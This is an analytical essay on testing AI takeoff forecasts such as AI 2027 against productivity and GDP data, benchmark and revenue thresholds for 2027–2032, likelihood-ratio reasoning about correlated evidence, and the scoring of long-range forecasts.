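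Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that business output grew at a rate of 3.7% while hours barely changed. These figures came out before the GDP revision, which will probably raise them. Over the whole year, productivity grew by 2.1%. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That is already below the 55.0% that economists expected for 2030 if AI progressed slowly, although the two figures may use different definitions.

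Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. AI may have contributed, but nearly half of this period came before ChatGPT was released. Even if AI caused the whole increase, an extra 0.7 points a year would be tiny compared with the 30% annual growth that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

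### Building AI and using it

Much of the recent growth comes from building AI. Business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Baker attributes almost all the growth in investment to AI, and much of the growth in consumer spending to rising share prices, which make shareholders feel richer. Investment and consumer spending could both fall if investors lost confidence in AI.

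GDP counts investment when a company buys equipment, then subtracts imports, because other countries produced them. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on imported computers. Only the remaining $3 billion can add to American GDP that year. The economist Menzie Chinn finds in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which also adds to output. But Baker reports that construction of other business buildings has been falling since the start of 2025, partly because data centres compete for the same workers.

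Using AI affects output differently. If an insurer pays for AI and processes the same claims as before, the purchase alone doesn't add to GDP, because GDP excludes what businesses use up in making other products. GDP rises only if the insurer or the workers it no longer needs produce more. The effect of AI use should therefore appear as higher productivity.

Total factor productivity is the best measure for this purpose, because it removes the effect of simply having more equipment. Its growth is

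g_A = g_Y − αg_K − (1 − α)g_L

where g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital and labour. If output grows by 4%, capital by 5% and hours by 1%, and capital's share is 0.4, total factor productivity grows by 4 − 2 − 0.6 = 1.4%. The tracker found no break in this series, although official annual figures come out several months after the year ends. A tester could learn more by looking only at industries that use AI but don't build or sell it. Faster growth in banking, law and insurance would be better evidence of useful AI than a boom in data centres.

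### Why output can lag behind capability

Capable AI may not raise output quickly, because firms take time to adopt it, as they did with electricity. Even firms that adopt it at once may look less productive for a while, because they have to train staff and redesign their work, and the accounts mostly don't count these efforts as output. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

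Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns five of them to rebuild its procedures around AI. It still pays for 100 people's work but sells what 95 produce, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. When the new procedures begin to raise output, measured productivity rises faster than true productivity, because nobody counted the earlier investment.

Flat productivity could reflect the early dip in the J-curve, or it could mean that AI isn't useful. If the J-curve is the cause, firms that adopted AI early should recover first, so comparing them with late adopters would help to decide between the explanations. American productivity shows no obvious dip at present. It has grown faster than in the previous decade, so any drag from unmeasured investment in AI has been too small to outweigh the gains from everything else.

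The economist Charles Jones expects a delay for a different reason. Production requires many tasks, and the *weak links*, the tasks that machines still do badly, limit total output. In the strictest case, every product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. In that case, if AI does a fraction s of the work at almost no cost, and everyone it replaces moves to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

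| Share of work that AI does | Output compared with no AI | Growth from automating one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.0% |
| 90% | 10 times | 11% |
| 98% | 50 times | 100% |

An economy that automates one more percentage point of its work each year would therefore grow only slightly faster for decades, then explosively as it neared full automation. Growth could still be moderate when AI already did half of all work. But very rapid automation would show up in growth despite weak links. If AI took over 10% of all work in a single year, and the people it replaced found other jobs, output would rise by 11% even at the start of automation.

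National accounts can also fail to show a takeoff inside an AI company. Statisticians generally value the research and software that a company makes for its own use at the cost of making them. If AI made researchers ten times as productive but the company's spending on staff and chips stayed the same, its measured output would hardly change until it sold something better.

### How long the accounts could stay quiet

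Several years before he published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could take over before economic growth accelerated. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The first official estimate of that quarter's output would come out around the end of January 2028, too late to serve as a warning.

If events were less dramatic, the delay could add up to nearly two years. The leading company might keep its best systems to itself for four months, as in *AI 2027*. Other firms might then need a year to put them to use, even if the gains were very large. The tracker averages over a year, so it responds slowly to change. If growth jumped from 2.2% to 6%, and a reading above 4% counted as strong evidence, the average would pass 4% after two quarters, and the figures would come out a month later.

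If growth instead rose by one percentage point a year, the average would take about two years and four months to pass 4%, so the total delay would be closer to four years. If AI spread as slowly as electricity, output could look normal for decades after a takeoff in research. Nobody has good evidence on which delay is most likely, because no past technology could do research on itself.

Ordinary growth in 2027 and 2028 would be very weak evidence against a research takeoff having begun in 2027. If ordinary growth had a 90% chance of occurring with such a takeoff and a 97% chance without one, the likelihood ratio would be 0.93, and observing it would lower a 20% probability of a takeoff only to about 19%. Growth of more than 5% over four quarters would be much stronger evidence that AI was transforming the economy, if it did not follow a slump and productivity was also rising quickly outside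 the technology industry.

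## Combining the indicators, year by year to 2032

Few indicators have a likelihood ratio far from 1, so a judgment about takeoff has to combine several. Multiplying their ratios together works only if the readings are independent, but many of them come from the same few companies and AI models.

### Counting each fact once

For two readings, A and B, the exact rule is

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A)

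where the last term compares how probable B is under each scenario once we already know A. Suppose five related benchmarks all show good scores, each with a ratio of 1.5. If every score gave new information, the combined ratio would be 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and would raise a 20% probability of takeoff to 66%. But if all five scores reflect one good new model, the other four hardly matter once we know the first. The combined ratio is then 1.5, and the probability rises only to 27%.

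Most cases lie between these extremes. If n readings are about equally strong and their errors follow bell curves with correlation ρ, then

combined LR = (product of the separate ratios)^(1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Here ρ measures how much the readings move together for reasons other than takeoff. With five benchmarks and ρ = 0.5, the combined ratio is 2.0, much closer to 1.5 than to 7.6. Nobody knows ρ precisely, so it is usually simpler to group readings that share a cause and give each group a single ratio. For example, revenue, share prices, data-centre construction and chip sales belong in one group.

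Related evidence can easily look independent, as it does in the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. The recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of the company's research gave late 2027, and its staff's estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The project's full model gave February 2027, after the forecasters discarded the simulations that were inconsistent with METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress.

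These dates are close together, but the methods all rely on what happened inside Anthropic in about the same year, and the forecasters name METR's report as their biggest source. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates would move later. A tester should count the dates as one piece of evidence, or two at most.

Agreement between two methods can also be less impressive than it looks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast as they would without it. She raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had reported a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match.

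But METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times. If better algorithms account for half of progress, that range implies a 2.6- to 25-fold gain for researchers, even before the adjustment for easy ideas. Almost any answer from the staff would have fallen within that range, so the agreement is weak evidence.

### An example from a 20% starting point

This example uses illustrative numbers to compare three scenarios. In the *fast* scenario, AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2029, unless someone deliberately slows it down, and progress then keeps accelerating. In the *slow* scenario, AI speeds up research only a little and spreads through the economy over decades. In the *strong-tool* scenario, AI roughly doubles the speed of research and sells very well, but each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, so there is no takeoff.

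The table gives the probability of each group of evidence under each scenario:

| Evidence at the end of 2026 | Fast | Slow | Strong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company appears to be progressing twice as fast as before | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Public capability scores are on their old trend | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| AI is still unreliable at long tasks in real work | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Revenue and investment are roughly on or above the *AI 2027* path | 60% | 30% | 60% |
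| Jobs, growth and interest rates look mostly ordinary | 90% | 98% | 95% |
| All five together | 6.5% | 2.6% | 12.8% |

The combined likelihood ratio for the fast scenario against the slow one is 6.5/2.6, or 2.5, which raises the probability of the fast scenario from 20% to 38%. Against the strong-tool scenario, the ratio is 0.5, and the same evidence lowers the probability from 20% to 11%. The updated probability depends on the rival scenario, so a report that gives one should also name the other.

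Including all three scenarios is better. If the fast scenario starts at 20% and the slow and strong-tool scenarios at 40% each, the events of 2026 lower the probability of the slow scenario to 14%, raise that of the strong-tool scenario to 69%, and leave that of the fast scenario almost unchanged at 17%.

Double counting would greatly change the result. A tester comparing only the fast and slow scenarios would give the fast one 96% instead of 38% if they treated METR's estimate, the staff polls, the amount of code, Anthropic's automation index and the new forecasts as five separate facts, each with a ratio of 2.5.

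### What to look for in 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2032

The tables below use year-end readings unless they give another date. A dagger (†) marks a threshold taken from a published forecast, target or estimate. The other thresholds are proposals, and a tester could reasonably change them before the figures come in, but not after. The tables omit the forward interest rate because its threshold is 5% every year, and a lower rate would leave the question open.

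**End of 2027**

| Indicator | Favours rapid automation | Counts against it | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress compared with 2024–2025 | A superhuman AI researcher†, or more than 3 times and rising at two companies | Below 1.3 times† | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Best public ECI score | About 204 or higher | About 186 or lower | In between |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | Above $500 billion | Below $180 billion | In between |
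| Employment in the most exposed occupations | Falling while other employment grows | Nothing yet | Little change |
| US growth over four quarters | Above 5% | Nothing yet | Below 5% |

The first row matters most, and it is a demanding test of Lifland and colleagues' November forecast. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If neither arrives by 2028 and nobody has slowed development, their forecast will have done badly, although a takeoff in 2028 or 2029 will still be possible.

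The revenue thresholds start from Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion in October 2026. If that kept growing at its third-quarter pace of 4.7 times a year, it would reach about $490 billion by the end of 2027, compared with about $180 billion if it doubled every year. Even the higher figure would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2, since a very good product could also earn that much.

**End of 2028**

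| Indicator | Favours rapid automation | Counts against it | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Outsiders confirm that an AI does research unaided, as OpenAI plans by March† | Progress below 1.5 times its 2024–2025 speed | Progress steady at about twice that speed |
| Length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | More than a working week | Less than two hours | In between |
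| Leading company's annualised revenue | Above $2 trillion | Below $300 billion | In between |
| Job thresholds for mid-2028 | At least three of the four passed, without a recession | None passed | One or two passed |
| US growth over four quarters | Above 5% | Nothing yet | Below 5% |

Outside confirmation is important in the first row because OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it announced that it had reached its previous target, the research intern. The second row starts from the 16 minutes that Naam calculated for OpenAI's agents in October 2026. If this doubled every four months, as in METR's trend, it would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2028, so reaching a working week by then would require faster growth than the trend. Reaching only two hours would mean doubling about every nine months.

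**End of 2030**

| Indicator | Favours rapid automation | Counts against it | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Matches the "rapid" description in the economists' survey† | Matches "slow" or less† | Matches "moderate"† |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | Above $4 trillion | Below $450 billion† | In between |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | Above 24%† | Below 8%† | In between |
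| Labour force participation | Below 59.1%† | Above 61.5%† | In between |
| US growth in the latest year | Above 5% | Below 3%, if AI has matched "rapid" for two years | Anything else |

By 2030 a tester can use the economists' forecasts as thresholds, which makes them harder to dispute afterwards. The revenue range runs from the top of PitchBook's estimate of the revenue Anthropic needed to justify its May 2026 valuation to a tenth of what Anthropic thinks all knowledge work is worth. Participation deserves less weight than the other rows, because an ageing population could push it below 59.1% even if AI had little effect.

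**End of 2032**

| Indicator | Favours rapid automation | Counts against it | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | People still have to check most work that takes longer than a day | Reliable in some professions but not others |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | Above $10 trillion | Below $1 trillion | In between |
| Share of people aged 25–54 with a job | Down 10 points without a recession | No lasting fall | A smaller lasting fall |
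| US growth in the latest year | Above 10% | Below 3% | 3% to 10% |

Growth below 3% in 2032 would count against explosive growth, but not necessarily against AI that can do most jobs, since most economists in the survey expected only modest growth even if AI advanced rapidly.

### When the indicators disagree

The most familiar conflict between the indicators is that AI improves quickly while employment barely changes. This suggests slow diffusion, though in the first year or so it could equally be the start of a takeoff inside AI companies. Measuring research speed would help tell the two apart. If AI that can reliably do whole jobs has been on sale for two years and employment in those jobs still hasn't changed, slow diffusion becomes the much better explanation.

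Rapid revenue growth with no speed-up in research would mean that AI is a strong product but not the start of a takeoff. Total revenue growth can also accelerate without any company growing faster. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If each keeps its pace, their combined revenue grows about fivefold in a year when Anthropic starts with a quarter of it, and nearly sevenfold when Anthropic starts with half. The acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share, so a tester should look at each company separately before treating faster total growth as evidence of a takeoff.

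In late 2026 the sharpest conflict is between METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic and Naam's finding that OpenAI's agents barely improved at completing real tasks reliably. If Cotra is right that researchers must be working about ten times as fast, it is hard to see how agents that manage only 16-minute tasks at 80% success could be responsible. One possible explanation is that a person can discard a failed attempt with little effort, so an unreliable assistant may still save a lot of time. The Indian Express reports that METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high.

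Cotra's argument also suggests a way to settle this. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows only at its old rate, so AI has to help researchers more and more to keep progress at twice its old speed. If Anthropic keeps up that speed throughout 2027 without adding computing power faster than before, the help from AI must still be growing. If the speed falls back towards normal, the strong-tool scenario becomes more likely.

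If every indicator goes flat, either progress has stalled or the measures have reached their ceilings. Revenue and reliability in real work are not near a ceiling, so a stall in those would be stronger evidence against the fast scenario than saturated benchmarks would. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has proposed also measuring the *perplexity* of its base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better, and it can keep falling long after the model has reached the top score on every benchmark. But it misses whatever a model gains in later training, so flat perplexity wouldn't prove that progress had stalled.

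### Deliberate slowdowns

AI companies could also miss a scenario's dates because they chose to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused other work on its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

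Slowdowns of this size explain very little. The blogger therandomarchivist writes in *2027* that OpenAI published safety documentation for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive publicly called on the industry to slow down. One of the company's unreleased models finished training in August or September, and another in September or October. The events of 2026 seem to have delayed public releases more than development. Laws could have a similar effect if they required safety tests before release but not before training.

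A longer pause would matter, and a tester can correct for it:

adjusted pace = scenario months covered / (calendar months − months of deliberate delay)

Suppose that by the end of 2027, 33 months after *AI 2027* came out, AI had progressed as far as the scenario predicted for its first 20 months. The pace would be 20/33, or 0.61. If the leading companies had all stopped training for six of those 33 months, the adjusted pace would be 20/27, or 0.74. Subtracting all six months favours the scenario, because researchers can still plan experiments and improve their methods during a pause.

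Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for slowdowns. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters assumed they did not. All of them now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, because they think this is more informative than guessing how likely governments and companies are to intervene.

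That is a sensible way to forecast the technology, but it makes the forecasts harder to refute. If 2028 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, a defender can point to any pause and argue that the condition wasn't met. Suppose, for illustration, that the fast scenario leaves a 20% chance of such a miss without a slowdown and a 90% chance with one, and that the slow scenario makes a miss 98% likely either way. The same miss would then have very different effects on a 20% probability of the fast scenario:

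| What the tester knows | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slowed development | 0.20 | 5% |
| There was a 30% chance of a slowdown | 0.42 | 9% |
| There was a major slowdown | 0.92 | 19% |

The forecasters could reduce this problem by defining a "substantial deliberate slowdown" in advance. One workable definition is a period of at least three months in a year when every leading company had the chips and staff to train a stronger model but either chose not to or was forbidden by law. If the pause was shorter, or if one company paused while its rivals continued, a missed date would still count against the forecast.

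A slowdown can itself be evidence for the fast scenario, because companies are more likely to stop when their models alarm them. If a major pause had a 30% chance under the fast scenario and a 15% chance under the slow one, observing one would double the odds on the fast scenario. But a pause after a hacking incident may only reflect poor security.

### Secrecy about internal models

Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, says the acceleration in AI progress appears only when companies' unreleased models are included. A tester who relies on public scores could notice the start of a takeoff several months late. Once a company releases a model, it helps to plot the model's score at the date training finished, if the company will disclose that date, because the release date also depends on when the company decided to sell the model.

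Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. If so, that is a good reason to redact them, but it leaves outsiders with little more than METR's conclusion. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team partly disagreed about what the evidence meant.

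Hidden evidence should have a likelihood ratio closer to 1. In the example above, a doubling of progress had a 50% chance under the fast scenario and 20% under the slow one, for a ratio of 2.5. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the same finding would have come out whatever the truth. The ratio would fall to

(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) ≈ 1.5

and the final probability against the slow scenario would fall from 38% to 27%. METR took no payment for the work and interviewed about fifteen members of staff, so 30% may be too harsh for its report. It would be too kind for an executive's remark, such as Google co-founder Sergey Brin's comment in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

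Companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate their progress, so a tester can't assume that the bias always goes in the same direction. Anthropic was about to sell shares when METR's report came out, and a company that appears to be automating research is worth more to many investors. But a doubling of progress would also cross the warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and in August the company said with more confidence in its public risk report than in the private version that this hadn't happened. It then stated in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

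The lack of an announcement is also weak evidence. If a company could hide a superhuman AI researcher for six months, then no announcement by December 2027 would show only that such a system probably didn't exist by June.

### When to give a scenario up

The AI Futures Project warned that the end of 2026 would probably be too early to be confident either way about a takeoff in 2027, and events have supported that warning. In August, the most aggressive version of the project's model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. By the project's reading of METR's report, AI did reach that speedup in November. If forecasts can change this much in three months, a tester who had dropped the scenario in August because it was running late would have been too hasty.

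The same surprise is a reason to be careful with the project's new dates. The project got February 2027 from its full model by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which were a small and unusual minority. That is the right procedure if both the model and METR's estimate are correct. But the model gave only a 4% chance to something that seems to have happened, so the model or the measurement may be wrong. The project is looking for mistakes in the model and hasn't reached a firm conclusion.

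A scenario can fail by missing its dates, by following a different path, or because the mechanism behind it doesn't work. These failures call for different responses:

- **Late dates.** Re-date the scenario once, using the pace multiplier and subtracting any deliberate slowdown. If it misses the new date by more than half the extra time it was given, treat any third version as a new scenario that has to earn its probability from the beginning. Without such a limit, a forecast that moves back a year every year can never fail.
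- **A different path.** Stop calculating an overall pace multiplier if the main indicators stay far apart for two years, for example with revenue ahead of the scenario and research at less than half its predicted pace. The dates may still be useful to somebody, but the story that connects them has gone wrong.
- **A broken mechanism.** Give up on a research takeoff before 2030 if AI progress is below 1.5 times its 2024–2025 speed at the end of 2028 and no major slowdown has occurred. At that point even a late start would leave too little time for the feedback to build up.

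The end of 2028 is a reasonable date for this decision because it also allows time to test the forecasts of those who most strongly expect a takeoff. Zvi, who takes the possibility of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 seriously, would find it surprising but not shocking if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that a plan should work whether or not the decisive events happen in 2027. Someone who gives up the forecast may therefore still have reason to prepare, since even a 5% chance of a takeoff may justify precautions.

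The slow scenario needs its own date, or its supporters could explain away every acceleration as another useful tool. They should abandon the scenario if two or more companies sustain at least three times the 2024–2025 speed for a year, outsiders with access to the unreleased models confirm it, and AI accounts for most of the increase. Narayanan and Kapoor have already conceded that they are most likely to be wrong about recursive self-improvement, so this would be a fair test of their view even if jobs and output still looked normal.

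## Judging forecasts whose outcomes are decades away

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2050, or of human extinction by 2100, in time for the score to be useful. For some forecasts, even waiting would hardly help. In a 2022 tournament, the median expert gave extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Nobody would be left to score these forecasts after an extinction, and humanity's survival to 2100 would barely separate the two groups, because the experts gave it a 94% chance and the superforecasters 99%, a likelihood ratio of 0.95.

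Anyone judging forecasts about outcomes decades away has to use a substitute for the outcome. The main substitutes are the forecasters' record on questions that resolve sooner, how they change their minds, how well they predict other skilled forecasters' answers, and early events that both sides of a disagreement accept as relevant.

### The record on nearer questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

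Four of those concerned AI test results. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
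| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same improvement in language models. If their correlation is 0.5, the formula for related evidence reduces the ratio to about 5 to 1.

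Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts had expected faster technological progress in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more.

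Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. Extrapolation is therefore a good baseline for any short-range forecast, but it can't show whether AI research will depart from its trend, which is what people disagree about.

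The most important result for long-range forecasts is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on risk by 2100. The most accurate participants disagreed about extinction risk about as much as everyone else did, so a judge can't simply adopt their estimate. A relationship may still emerge, since 38 questions are few and the groups' scores were close. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes is therefore 9 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', while a no is 0.92 times as likely, so only a yes would strongly favour either group.

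### More recent misses

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

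That miss was less serious than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

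The panel's forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original trend. At the more recent rate of one doubling every four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. The panel seems to have relied on the original trend after the faster one had replaced it.

These misses were all underestimates, so it is reasonable to raise the panel's short-range forecasts of AI capability. Moving its AGI date earlier by the same proportion would be harder to justify, because a benchmark can saturate long before AI can do every job.

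### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

The best direct evidence on long-range forecasts comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997. Respondents judged how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also judged how likely various borders were to change. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

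The *Brier score* measures accuracy as the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't, so lower scores are better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other respondents 0.057. When specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), and as forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew 2.5 times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

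Some expertise can therefore still be useful after 25 years. But the samples were tiny, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and respondents spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. A fast takeoff would not be such a subject, and there are no earlier cases of AGI from which to calculate a base rate.

The 1997 respondents also forecast nuclear war, in a way that closely resembles the problem with AI risk:

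| Chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such war had occurred by 2022, so the specialists have the better record. But their forecasts for 2047 and 2097 are almost the same as everyone else's, so the record doesn't help in choosing between the two groups' long-range forecasts. The record also depends on a single outcome, since the specialists would have scored worse if a war had broken out. Similarly, every year without an AI catastrophe improves the scores of people who think one unlikely, whether or not they have judged the risk well.

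### How much a rational forecaster should move

A judge can also assess a forecaster before the outcome is known by looking at how their probability changes. A rational forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who says 20% today but expects to say 30% on average next year should raise their forecast to 30% now.

From this rule, Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive how much a probability should move in total. They add up the squares of all its changes until the question resolves. For a forecast that starts at p, the expected total is

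E[sum of squared changes] = p(1 − p)

For a 20% forecast, the expected sum of squared changes is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, however the news arrives. If the answer comes all at once, the forecast has an 80% chance of falling to zero, a squared change of 0.04, and a 20% chance of rising to one, a squared change of 0.64. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.16. If the forecast first moves to either 0% or 40%, with equal chances, and then resolves, the total still averages 0.16.

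A rational forecaster's probabilities should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. Much more movement suggests overreaction to news, and much less suggests stubbornness. Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. AI forecasters see a new model or survey almost every week, and most of these are weak evidence. They may therefore change their minds too often in ordinary months and not enough when something important happens.

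The test works well on hundreds of forecasts but poorly on a single forecast. For a forecast that starts at 50%, a sum of squared changes above 2.69 would be evidence of irrationality at the usual 5% level. A swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so the forecaster would have to make about 67 such swings to fail the test.

A single forecast that moves too little never proves anything, because the news may come all at once. If the expected total of squared changes for a 20% extinction forecast, 0.16, were spread evenly from 2027 to 2100, the forecast would move by about 4.7 points a year. But a commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* describes someone who sees a 50% chance of doom, spread evenly over the next ten years. That person's estimate would typically change by about 0.1 points a week, with a large jump only if doom arrived.

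The averaging rule also limits how often a low estimate should become a high one. Someone who puts the chance of AI extinction at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 10%, since otherwise the average of their future estimates would exceed 1%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed such limits in 2023, but added that a person who finds their old estimate unreasonable should admit the mistake rather than stay close to that estimate for consistency. If most of the superforecasters who gave 1% in 2022 were at 10% by 2030, their original estimates would look too low. But they could all have made the same mistake, so this would count as one failure rather than eighty separate ones.

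Long-range forecasts should also be consistent with each other. A constant 1% annual risk adds up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, over a century, and people tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate. In Tetlock's data, most forecasts that gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years rose too slowly for later dates. This check must be applied to AI with care, because the risk need not be constant. A forecast of 20% by 2050 and 21% by 2100 is coherent if nearly all the danger comes when AGI first arrives.

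### Moving AGI dates

The authors of *AI 2027* have changed their dates several times, and critics have treated this as a sign of bad forecasting. The AI Futures Project has published a history of its forecasters' medians going back to 2018. These are Lifland's since the scenario came out, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks:

| Date of forecast | Median | Main reason for the change |
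|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and the trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | 2035 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

The formula p(1 − p) doesn't apply to dates, because they have no fixed scale. Augenblick and Rabin show that the squared changes in a forecaster's expected date should add up, on average, to the fall in the forecast's variance. The squares of Lifland's changes of 2, 2 and 1.5 years add up to about 10. If his forecast started with a standard deviation of ten years, which is only a guess, its variance was 100, and changes of this size would be expected if that variance fell by about a tenth. That seems reasonable for a year of rapid change, although the theorem applies to means and he reports medians.

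Kokotajlo's dates are harder to compare over time because the earlier ones were for AGI and the later ones have mostly been for the Automated Coder.

A long drift in one direction would not prove that a forecaster is irrational either. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, responds to complaints like that of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that other people's beliefs move slowly in directions he had foreseen years earlier. Lewis points out that only the *average* change has to be zero. A small change in one direction can be predictably more likely if the rarer change in the other direction is large.

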